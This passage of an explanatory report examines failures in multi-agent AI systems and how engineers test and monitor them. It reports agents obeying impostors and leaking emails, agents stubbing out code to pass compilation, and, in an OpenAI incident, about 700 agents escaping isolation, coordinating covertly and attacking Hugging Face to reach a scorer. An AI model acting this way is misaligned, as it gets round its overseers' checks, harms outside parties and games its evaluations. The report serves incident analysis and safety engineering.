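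In the pricing experiments, demand came from a formula, so buyers could not search harder or bargain. In real markets, buyers could also have agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulation from Microsoft, has agents on both sides. Customers' agents search for businesses, ask questions, negotiate and pay, while other agents act for the businesses. The customers and businesses are invented, so researchers can measure how much the customers gain and compare it with what ideal agents would have achieved. They can also test whether the agents are biased or easy to manipulate. A two-sided simulation can show whether buyers' agents push prices down or become another weak point.

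### Exhausting a shared resource

Agents can also harm one another by each taking slightly too much of something they share. Suppose five agents fish in a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they take their catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100 tonnes. If each agent takes 10 tonnes, 50 remain and the lake refills. If each takes 12, only 40 remain, and these grow to 80. After the next catch 20 remain, which grow to 40. In the third month the agents try to take 60 tonnes, but only 40 are left.

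An agent that takes 12 tonnes a month would pass a test on its own lake, because the remaining 88 tonnes would grow back to a full lake each month. Five agents that each took 12 tonnes a month from a shared lake would deplete it.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation of three shared-resource problems. Five agents, all running the same model, draw on a shared resource each month and can discuss how much to take. Only the most powerful models kept the resource from running out, and even the best of them did so in less than 54% of runs. That figure is for 2024 models and should not be applied to current ones.

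Communication was key to success in GovSim because it helped agents that shared a lake avoid emptying it, which would have hurt them all. The sellers' agents could harm buyers without communicating, and sellers who cooperate gain at the expense of buyers, who take no part in the cooperation. A general rule that agents should communicate more, or less, would therefore be wrong in one of the two cases.

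One possible reason for the collapses is that the agents don't foresee the long-term effect of their harvests. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a prompt meant to supply that foresight by telling the agents how much each of them can take before the resource shrinks in the next month. In the lake, that would be 10 tonnes each. Somebody has to know this number and give it to every agent, which is easy in a simulation but not among companies that guard their data. Even with the number, an agent may take more if its owner rewards a larger catch. More recent work therefore looks at how agents could govern themselves. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) studies this in GovSim and draws on other research into elected leaders, reputations and sanctions.

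### Two weeks with six agents

Simulations leave out many of the problems of real deployments, such as broken software and requests from strangers. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) let twenty AI researchers interact with six agents for two weeks and encouraged the researchers to find weaknesses. Four agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used Kimi K2.5, and two (Doug and Mira) used Claude Opus 4.6. All six were built with OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal assistants.

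Each agent had long-term memory, an email account and its own virtual computer, which ran day and night. The agents could run any command, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own instructions. People and agents talked on Discord, a group messaging service. Each agent had an owner who controlled its settings, and one researcher owned both Doug and Mira. But anybody on the server could write to the agents, so they received requests from many people.

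The longest exchange between agents began when a researcher who was not their owner told Ash and Flux to keep replying to each other, each time with a follow-up question. It lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The agents also designed a procedure for coordinating their work that nobody had requested, and Flux set up a program to check indefinitely for messages from Ash.

This exchange is less alarming than its length suggests, because it came to fewer than 7,000 tokens a day and the agents were following an instruction that did not say when to stop. A limit on how many replies the agents could send without a message from the owner would have ended it. Shapira and colleagues staged the exchange after an earlier scare, in which the agents seemed to be stuck in a loop and the owner shut Flux down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

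Unsafe practices could also spread from one agent to another. A researcher persuaded Ash to follow rules in an online document that the researcher could edit. After the researcher changed the rules, Ash removed people from the Discord server and tried to get other agents to shut down. Without being asked, it also sent the document to Jarvis and explained its purpose. Shapira and colleagues do not report that Jarvis acted on the rules, so the case shows only how control could spread to a second agent.

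### One agent or two

The trial produced eleven main case studies and five attempts that did not go as the researchers expected. The table sorts some of the events by whether a single agent could have failed in the same way.

| Event | Was a second agent necessary? |
|---|---|
| Two agents replied to each other for at least nine days | Yes |
| An agent passed on rules that an outsider could edit | Yes, for the spread |
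| An agent took its own messages for those of a twin | Probably not |
| An agent started background programs that had no end | No |
| An agent gave an outsider a list of 124 emails | No |
| An agent disabled its owner's email program to protect an outsider's secret | No |
| An agent obeyed an outsider who used its owner's name | No |

The third event was about six minutes of confusion while Flux was talking to Ash. Shapira and colleagues consider it unique to communication between agents. But it came from how the channel labelled Flux's own messages, so a test with one agent in a shared channel might have exposed it.

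Only two of the eleven main cases, the endless exchange and the spread of the rules, were failures that needed a second agent. Another case was a success, in which Doug taught Mira how to download research papers. The failures in the other eight could have happened with a single agent, though most involved several people. Shapira and colleagues found that the agents tended to satisfy whoever had spoken most urgently, recently or forcefully, and had no reliable way to tell an owner from a stranger. Conflicts between people with different interests can therefore cause failures even with only one agent.

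Having a second agent sometimes helped. When a researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, for access to files, Doug refused and Mira complied. The two later discussed the requests, Doug warned that they looked like manipulation, and Mira decided to stop complying.

In another case, someone claimed to be Doug and Mira's owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents rightly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking that same account. If the account had been stolen, the thief would have reassured them both. Each agent treated the other's agreement as confirmation, but it was weaker evidence than it seemed because both had relied on the same flawed check.

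### Repairs and rates

Several of these failures have ordinary fixes. An agent can recognise its owner by a permanent account number, which a stranger can't copy by changing a display name. Ash checked this number when an impostor wrote in a channel where it had already refused the impostor's requests, but not when the impostor opened a new private channel. Limits on storage and background programs would have contained other failures. Shapira and colleagues suggest checking the account number as a partial remedy, but it works only within Discord. They did not measure the effect of any fix.

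They are more pessimistic about instructions planted in documents or messages. A language model receives its owner's instructions and everyone else's text as one stream, so they argue that no prompt can reliably separate the two. Engineers can still limit the damage by restricting what an agent can do, whatever it reads. The agents in this trial had almost no such restrictions, so the results are a poor guide to how a system with tight permissions would perform.

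The trial also cannot show how often such failures occur. Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate rates, since a single example is enough to prove that a weakness exists. The participants were looking for failures, and the researchers did not document every unsuccessful attempt to cause one. For example, several people tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. People also initiated most of the agents' actions, partly because the scheduling software often broke down, so the agents did much less on their own during the two weeks than it might seem.

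## Deployed systems: how they are built, tested and monitored

Most companies give their agents much less freedom than the six agents in that trial had. They limit how much an agent can do before a person steps in, and often set the order of the work in advance.

### Short runs and fixed workflows

Between April and November 2025, Melissa Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed the teams behind 20 deployed systems and surveyed 306 people who build agents (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025). Their main survey results cover the 86 systems that were in production or in a pilot. The sample includes both single agents and groups of agents.

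Of the 60 systems with data on how many steps they took before a person intervened, 68% took at most ten and 47% took fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 case studies, the developers had set the sequence of tasks. One of these systems, which helps clinicians get insurance approval for treatment, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The agent decides only how to do each task. Only one of the 20 systems explored without such constraints, and it did so in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the live systems.

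Developers also limited the damage a mistake could do. One agent that investigates outages can write a bug report, but only an engineer can change the running system. Another agent has the same access rights as the employee who uses it. About half of the surveyed systems mainly served a company's own staff, and only 8% mainly served other software.

These companies therefore got much of their reliability by avoiding complicated interaction rather than solving the problems it causes. Melissa Pan and colleagues describe this as a deliberate trade of capability for control. It is a sound engineering choice, close to the approach of Leveson and colleagues, who prefer removing a hazard to adding backups. But few of the companies were running a team of freely interacting agents, so we can't tell from their experience whether engineers could make one equally reliable.

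The sample also favours successful projects, because the study covers systems that had reached users. It leaves out abandoned projects, including any that failed because the agents interfered with one another. Many participants came through the researchers' professional networks, and some companies could not take part because of their own policies. The data are now about a year old, although the Gradient Institute's interviews in mid-2026 suggest that designed coordination between agents was still rare outside programming.

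### What developers test

Among 31 systems in the survey, 74% relied on people to check results, 52% used a language model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no standard set of tasks with known answers. Such sets are expensive to build, and in some fields developers find out about mistakes late. The developers of the insurance system may learn of an error only when a patient's approval is delayed or somebody loses money.

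All the interviewed teams that used a model as a judge combined it with human review. Experts reviewed the answers to which the judge gave low confidence, as well as a random sample of those to which it gave high confidence. The random sample matters because a judge with the same weaknesses as the agent may give high confidence to a wrong answer.

Researchers can study open-source projects more closely because anyone can run their tests. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examines ten popular agent systems, five of which use several agents. It focuses on ordinary code that depends on the model's output. When a model's reply contains a tool call, for instance, this code reads the tool's name, looks it up in a list and passes on the arguments. An engineer can test this without a model by supplying a made-up reply that names a nonexistent tool.

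On average, the projects' tests ran 44% of the lines of this code, ranging from 5% to 93%. A test can run a faulty line and still pass, so Xiong and colleagues also planted small errors in the code (mutation testing). The existing tests detected only 34% of them. The detection rate was about as low for the five multi-agent systems (33%) as for the five single agents (34%). Within the systems, developers had tested the code that directs work between agents less well than the code that decides whether a tool may run. The possible situations are harder to list for the code that directs work.

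Xiong and colleagues then built a program that uses a language model to write tests for this code. Its tests detected 43 of 250 past bugs, compared with 2 for the best general-purpose test generator. It also found 122 bugs in the latest versions of the ten systems, of which 88 were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time of the paper. Some failures that look like bad judgement by an agent may therefore be ordinary software bugs.

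*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects and found few tests for unusual inputs, attacks or failures that develop over several tool calls. The study covers only the projects' public files, so developers may run further tests in private. But if a multi-agent system fails after so little testing, that doesn't show that testing can't work.

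### Testing a system whose output varies

Because an agent's results vary between runs, testers need to set a minimum success rate and run the agent enough times to show that it meets that rate. Suppose the travel service may go live only if it books at least 95% of trips correctly, and it succeeds on 97 of 100 test trips. At the usual 95% confidence level, its true success rate could still be as low as 92%, so the testers can't approve it yet. A 97% success rate over 1,000 trips would be enough.

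The number of runs also depends on the size of the change testers want to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 85%, they need about 700 runs of each version, while a rise from 30% to 80% takes fewer than 20. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes early prompt changes with effects of about that size, so the developers could start with about 20 test questions. Once a system works well, the remaining improvements are smaller and take many more runs to test.

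Two good runs may take different steps, so Anthropic recommends judging the final state, with checkpoints in long tasks. For the travel service, a test should check that there is one ticket with the right name, cities and date, and that nothing else has changed.

Engineers can test the connection between two agents by altering a message passed between them. For example, they can take a real message from the chatbot to the booking agent, delete the departure city, and count how often the booking agent asks for it instead of guessing. Planted errors did far more harm in some team structures than in others, so engineers should repeat this test whenever they reorganise the team.

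Replay helps engineers test repairs. The software records everything that the tools returned during a failed run, then gives the repaired version the same responses. This separates the effect of the repair from changes in flight prices or websites. Replay stops working when the repaired agent searches for something new, because the recording has no response for a search that the old version never made.

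After these narrower tests, engineers still need to test the whole system with every agent running. In their work on reliability engineering, Rong Pan and colleagues list three ways to make failures appear sooner: heavier use, more difficult or corrupted input, and harsher operating conditions. For the travel service, heavier use could mean booking hundreds of trips at once, which might reveal agents competing for the last seat.

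### Monitoring a running system

Customers will make requests that no tester thought of, so engineers also monitor the live system. They first need linked traces, which means that the software gives each request a number and every agent attaches that number to its messages and tool calls. Without it, the company has separate logs for each agent, and engineers can't easily trace a wrong hotel booking back to a message about the flight.

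Engineers can then set alarms on things that software can count, such as failed tool calls, cost per trip or repeated actions by an agent. Counts don't show whether a trip suits the customer, so people or an AI judge also check a random sample of finished bookings. A serious alarm should trigger a circuit breaker that stops further payments. Engineers can then roll the service back to the last version that worked. The payments have to stop first because a rollback doesn't recover money already paid to an airline.

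Rong Pan and colleagues advise developers to specify an agent's work as carefully as they would a junior operator's, but to restrict its authority as they would an untrusted account's. Separate software should enforce the restrictions so that the agent can't waive them.

Monitoring each agent separately can miss a problem in the whole system. Suppose that each message between the travel agents leads, on average, to r further messages. One request then produces this many messages:

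1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

If each message triggers an average of r further messages, a request produces an average of 1/(1 − r) messages in total, provided r is below 1. The total is 10 messages at r = 0.9 and 20 at r = 0.95. An agent that replies slightly more often can therefore double the traffic while still answering quickly and without tool errors. If r reaches 1, the average total has no limit. An alarm on messages per request would detect the growth, and similar alarms could detect other failures of the group.

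| Signal from the whole system | Failure it may reveal | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More messages per request | Agents keep replying to one another | Customers are planning more complicated trips |
| The same sub-task assigned again and again | Agents pass work back and forth | A tool was briefly unavailable |
| A reviewer that approves nearly everything | The reviewer shares the worker's blind spot | The work has improved |

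Because each signal has a harmless explanation, false alarms are a serious problem. Suppose 1% of 10,000 daily trips go wrong, and a monitor flags 70% of the bad trips and 5% of the good ones. It raises 565 alarms a day, and 70 of them are correct. Staff who find nothing wrong in about seven out of eight alarms may stop checking carefully.

Little public evidence shows how well monitors work in deployed systems. Anthropic tracks patterns in its agents' decisions and interactions, without reading users' conversations, and reports that this helped it find the causes of failures, but it gives no detection or false-alarm rate. The warning program that Pitre and colleagues tested on debates would probably raise a larger share of false alarms in a system that rarely fails, because half of the test debates ended in a wrong answer.

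Failures also come in clusters. If an airline's website goes down, a hundred bookings may fail for that one reason, and a monitor that counts them as a hundred separate failures will wrongly indicate that the agents have become worse. Rong Pan and colleagues warn that this kind of dependence between failures undermines simple statistical methods for detecting change.

### Anthropic's research system

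Two detailed engineering reports describe how developers built and repaired large teams of agents. Companies choose what to publish and rarely describe teams of agents they gave up on. Both reports also come from people at Anthropic, which sells the models. The reports are good evidence that certain faults occurred and that developers could repair them, but they are not good evidence of how often such projects succeed.

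Anthropic's research system answers complex questions. A lead agent plans the work and creates other agents to search for different parts of the answer in parallel, and a final agent adds the citations. Early versions of these agents created 50 others for a simple question, searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, and distracted one another with updates.

Vague instructions caused some of the failures. The lead agent would give an instruction as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker then studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Each worker did something reasonable, so testing any one of them alone would have found little wrong. Anthropic changed the lead agent's prompt so that every worker received an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. It also added rules about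 team size, ranging from one agent for a simple fact to more than ten for complex research.

Anthropic's human testers noticed that its agents preferred websites designed to rank highly in search engines over academic papers, and adding advice to the prompts helped. When users complained that agents had missed obvious information, the developers couldn't tell why until they added full traces. Because an agent might be halfway through a task when its software is updated, Anthropic runs the old and new versions side by side and gradually moves traffic to the new one.

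The developers still found that small changes to the lead agent could unpredictably change how the workers behaved, which supports the case for testing the whole team. They had also kept interaction simple. At the time of the report, workers could not coordinate with one another, and the lead agent could not redirect them while they worked. Anthropic accepted the resulting delays because these limits made the system easier to coordinate.

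In an internal Anthropic evaluation, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as workers outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. This is a relative gain, so it could be a rise from 20% to 38% or from 50% to 95%. Anthropic does not give the team's score or the single agent's.

Teams also cost more to run. Anthropic's single agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. On a separate test of web browsing, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens. Much of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from extra computation, though a team can also read more than fits into one agent's context. The tasks also suited division. One was to find the board members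 of every information technology company in the S&P 500, which workers could look up company by company.

### Sixty-four agents and one engineer

In 2025 Anthropic considered most programming a poor fit for teams of agents because too little of it could be done in parallel. Just over a year later, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) described up to 64 agents working at once on one program.

Bun runs JavaScript programs. It consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, and it suffered from crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause these problems. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and now works at Anthropic, supervised about 50 automated workflows that translated it into Rust in 11 days, mostly with a Claude model that was not yet public. Typically, one agent wrote a piece of code, two others looked for reasons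 it was wrong, and another applied the corrections.

The first full run went wrong after about two minutes. The agents shared one copy of the code, and some ran commands that set aside, restored or discarded everyone's unsaved changes. Each command is normal for a programmer working alone, so the failure was structural. Sumner banned the commands and divided the agents among four separate copies, and the work resumed.

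Another problem came from the instructions. The agents were told to make the code compile, so they replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify the workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behavior stopped within hours.

He had unusually strong checks. The old program defined the right behavior, and Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so they could run on both versions.

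| Check | What it caught | What it missed or couldn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | About 16,000 errors at one stage, which the agents then fixed | Mistakes in logic, and some memory errors in the 4% of the code marked "unsafe" |
| Tests | Failures in 972 test files at first | 19 known regressions, found after every test had passed |
| Reviewing agents | Faults in code that compiled, such as memory that the program would free twice | Unknown |

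On one platform, the tests made almost 1.4 million checks. One of the regressions they missed came from a line that both checked a condition and added a file to a list. Rust leaves such checks out of the released version of a program, so only the debugging version added the file. The developers have since fixed all 19 regressions, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one.

The reviewing agents saw only the changed code, not the reasoning behind it. This removes one source of shared error, but the reviewers were also copies of Claude, and Sumner doesn't report how many faults they missed or how many false alarms they raised.

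Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has used the new version of Bun since June 17. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found a Bun version number that was not yet on general release in his own copy of Claude Code. This confirms that Anthropic was using the software but does not show that it is reliable.

The project shows that one engineer can repair coordination failures in a large group of agents while the agents are working. But these agents had little need to negotiate, because they worked from shared written rules and lists of errors. The project also had an older version of the product that defined the right answer, which most new products lack.

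### How much people can check

The rewrite added about a million lines of code. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, to read them. Sumner read a lot of the code, but he also relied on checking that the reviewing agents caught differences between the two versions.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured the same pressure at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a one-year goal of doubling the number of code changes each engineer completed with the help of AI. The study covered 196,212 proposed changes by 802 developers. By April 2026 the company had about 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

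| Review of proposed changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Since the total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, these shares imply that about nine times as many went through without any human review. The number of changes with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, but there were also more reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

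Code quality did not visibly collapse. The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues caution that these measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that becomes harder to maintain. The company also had the unusual advantage of no limits on spending for AI tools, so other companies may have more trouble.

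Most of the deployed systems in the 2025 survey depended on human checking, which takes more of people's time as agents do more. A team that takes 1,000 steps needs 100 reviews if a person checks it every ten steps. Using an AI reviewer instead saves time but brings back the problem of shared errors. He et al. recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review, keep track of the code that people no longer read, and set targets for the depth of review as well as for output.

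## Incident reports: what investigations of real failures show

After a serious accident, investigators work backwards from the damage, sometimes with records that outsiders would not normally see. Two well-documented cases involve automated systems that reacted to one another: a stock market crash in 2010 and an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company in July 2026. In both, ordinary checks could have caught some of the faults, but other problems arose only because many programs were running at once.

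### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell nearly 1,000 points and then regained much of the loss. The crash briefly erased $1 trillion in value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, took almost five months to publish their full explanation, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*.

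The market was already nervous about a debt crisis in Greece. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. According to the passage quoted in Mother Jones' *What caused flash crash* (2010), the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Tying sales to volume is normally sensible, because a busy market can absorb a large order more easily.

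High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly, at first bought many of the contracts. About ten minutes later they began selling forcefully to reduce their holdings, as The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010) explains. They also passed contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume but added few real buyers. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. Buyers became scarce, first for the E-Mini and then for individual shares.

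A simplified model shows how the loop works. Suppose that other trading adds up to B contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands T times within the minute, counting the first sale. If the program sells S contracts in one minute, in the next it sells

0.09 × (B + T × S)

The program's sales settle at about 10% of B if each contract changes hands once, and at about 20% if each changes hands six times, although nobody has decided to sell more. If each contract changed hands more than 11 times, sales would keep accelerating until the program had no contracts left.

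### A disputed cause and a remedy for the whole market

By one account, a simple component fault caused the crash: the fund's selling program had no minimum price. But Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that several market participants denied that the fund's sale caused the crash. If they were right, a minimum price might not have prevented it.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. For the version published in 2017, they compared every E-Mini transaction that day with those of the three days before, and found that the fastest traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. An alarm that compared these traders' programs with their past behavior might therefore not have gone off during the crash.

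US markets afterwards began automatically pausing trading in individual shares whose prices move too far within a few minutes. A pause gives people time to judge whether a price makes sense, which loosens the tight coupling that Perrow thought made accidents inevitable. It can also interrupt a spiral no matter which trader started it, so the markets could adopt pauses without first settling the dispute about the cause. However, a pause also stops people who have good reasons to trade, and it requires an authority that every trader has to obey.

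### About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on tasks from ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although no person had told them to.

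These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three estimate that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

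Many of the agents had concluded that their tasks were impossible and were looking for a way to pass anyway. They hoped to find information about the scorer at Hugging Face. They had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer, but OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents already had an answer that would have passed. Hundreds of agents thus worked for days based on one mistaken reading of the paper.

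The agents also organised themselves. One with a large computing budget began to hand out work, and it sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work traceable to it. Nobody had designed this agent as an orchestrator, so a system diagram drawn before the test would have shown no connection between it and the others.

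Some agents announced a "hold" when they wanted others to wait, or a "veto" when they objected to a plan. One agent announced a countdown so that others could object before it took over a job whose owner had stopped responding. The owner later returned and thanked it. Another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead with a riskier plan. Agents also overwrote one another's work, and one accidentally posted under another's name.

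### Why agents joined the attack

On July 11, after one agent reported an early success against Hugging Face, the share of agents on the message board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated for this reason but continued after another agent sent it a "GO" message with a six-minute deadline.

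Most of the agents seem to have joined because the attack looked useful for their own tasks, and pressure from other agents was probably not the main reason. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several motives. Of the 100, 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 25 had received an assignment and 21 wanted to help the others. The investigators did not check these labels carefully.

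Agents could also restrain one another through messages. One agent asked the group whether to email the owner of a private dataset for access. Another objected that this would be manipulating a stranger, and the first agent dropped the idea. But none of the agents whose records the investigators searched tried to alert a person to the attack.

### The engineering reading

OpenAI clearly required the agents to be isolated from one another, but the system did not isolate them. OpenAI had also given agents tasks that probably had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. An unsolved task isn't necessarily impossible, but the testers could have reviewed those 198 first.

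OpenAI had also had warnings. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that in late May an internal team noticed an agent using an earlier message board. On June 27, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were communicating, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system, which also erased the agents' messages, and resumed testing on July 7. By the next day, agents had found another way to communicate.

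The leaders responding to the outage had not understood how important communication between the agents was. They repaired the weaknesses they knew about and got the system running again. A regression test would have placed two agents in the rebuilt system and checked whether either could get a message to the other.

### The structural reading

Wijk and colleagues believe that the group achieved some results that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. This was partly because agents volunteered for experiments that risked ruining their own tasks. An agent can't use the result of an experiment that ends its run, but the rest of the group can. Some agents looked for volunteers that had little computing budget left and pressured those that were reluctant.

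If the investigators are right, testers could not have discovered what the group could do by testing one agent, even for a long time. But their conclusion is a judgment, because nobody repeated the test with isolated agents that had the same total computing budget. Some of the group's success may therefore have come from extra computation.

OpenAI also acknowledges that agents can combine weaknesses in ways that "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately". Isolating agents is an ordinary engineering requirement, but engineers can likewise only test it on the system as a whole. A test with one agent can show whether that agent can reach the internet, but testers need at least two agents to find out whether agents can reach each other.

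### What OpenAI changed

The first three rows of the table address faults that the engineering reading emphasises, and the last two address the interaction between agents.

| Problem | Possible remedy | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failed | Add independent barriers and test them with several agents | It has tightened network restrictions and is adding more isolated environments |
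| Some tasks probably had no solution | Remove such tasks, or let agents stop safely | It is expanding training that rewards agents for identifying broken tasks or stopping |
| Staff saw warnings but let a run continue | Decide in advance who must stop a run | Staff should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false |
| Agents adopted one another's goals | Train and test agents in groups | It is building training that teaches agents to distrust unauthorised instructions |
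| Nobody recognised the importance of the communication | Treat unexpected coordination as an alarm | It is making unauthorised coordination between agents a reason to escalate |

OpenAI also now requires automated monitoring of a model's reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. It had such monitors before the incident but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In a test OpenAI created afterwards, the model was less prone to attack other systems when it ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for customers. The largest reduction was more than 100-fold.

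These results favour the view that ordinary engineering can manage such failures, since they suggest that existing safeguards could have prevented most of the harm. However, OpenAI ran the tests itself after the incident, and used what it had learned to improve the monitors. The monitors may do worse on a kind of coordination that nobody has seen before. OpenAI has not yet shown how well the new training works with groups of agents.

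### Limits of the investigation

Some of the agents' records were incomplete or inaccurate, and root-cause analysis is unreliable if it depends on such records alone. The investigators compared the agents' records with the messages on the board. Future investigations will need records that the agents can't change.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, instead of the planned two days. They first worked with about 285 records that OpenAI had selected for signs of the intrusion, a sample that would exaggerate how many agents took part. On the third visit they received 1,196 records of agents that had used the message board, some of which they already had. They learned only then that a name they had taken for a phase of a joint project belonged to an agent, usually the one that assigned much of the work.

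OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, which did not include how the behavior arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective or whether its planned fixes would work. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published account, but the investigators say they note every removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. METR acknowledges that it made some decisions about wording and redactions partly to keep companies willing to invite outside investigators, but it stands by its conclusions.

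The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading. The investigators found no sign that the model had lied to them but could not rule it out. This is another case of correlated errors, here between the agents doing the analysis and the system under investigation.

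METR had proposed a fuller kind of investigation soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, companies would log such incidents systematically, and independent researchers would lead or review investigations of the most serious ones. The researchers could run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. They might also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behavior disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

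The investigators at OpenAI interviewed staff and read many records, but they could not run the main model, and its training was outside their scope. So they could describe in detail what the agents did, but could not establish why the model tended to do it. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication came from training in which agents were supposed to work together. If so, part of this group failure came from a tendency that engineers could look for in each new model.

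### Reporting rules that assume one cause

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, January 2026) objects that the European Commission's draft guidance on this duty assumed that an incident is a single occurrence caused by one system.

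One of their examples is the German fuel market, where pricing programs began to react to one another and prices rose without any explicit agreement. A fuel company that examined its own program might find it working as intended and conclude that there was nothing to report. They also mention an attacker who split a cyberattack into harmless-looking tasks for Anthropic's model Claude. No single task would clearly have counted as an incident under the draft.

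Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the guidance to cover harm that comes from interaction or builds up over many events. They also want confidential ways for users, researchers and whistleblowers to report incidents, which the draft lacked. Outsiders can be the first to notice a problem that involves several companies, because each company mainly sees its own system.

The Hugging Face attack shows how hard it can be for one company to identify the cause of an incident. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until July 20, after a new alert and a comparison of evidence with Hugging Face. A useful reporting system would let a company report harm before it knows the cause, and let other companies add to the same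 report.

### Why incident reports give no failure rate

Incident reports show how a failure developed, but they don't count the runs that went well, so they can't establish how often failures happen. According to The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents at major AI companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The failure rate would be high if those incidents came from a thousand runs, but very low if they came from a hundred million.

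The number of agents in an incident doesn't solve this problem, because the attack by about 700 agents counts as one failure, just as a hundred bookings that fail because one website is down count as one. If a company had run 20 large tests of this kind and one had ended in an attack, the observed rate would be 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%.

Investigators also hear mainly about failures that cause visible damage. OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another messages since May, but OpenAI's leaders did not recognise the problem until the agents had attacked another company. Similar groups of agents may have formed elsewhere without doing noticeable harm.

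Hindsight also affects how people judge the warnings. The June 27 alert now looks like a clear reason to stop the test. To judge whether the staff on call made a bad decision given what they knew then, we would need to know how many similar alerts had been harmless.

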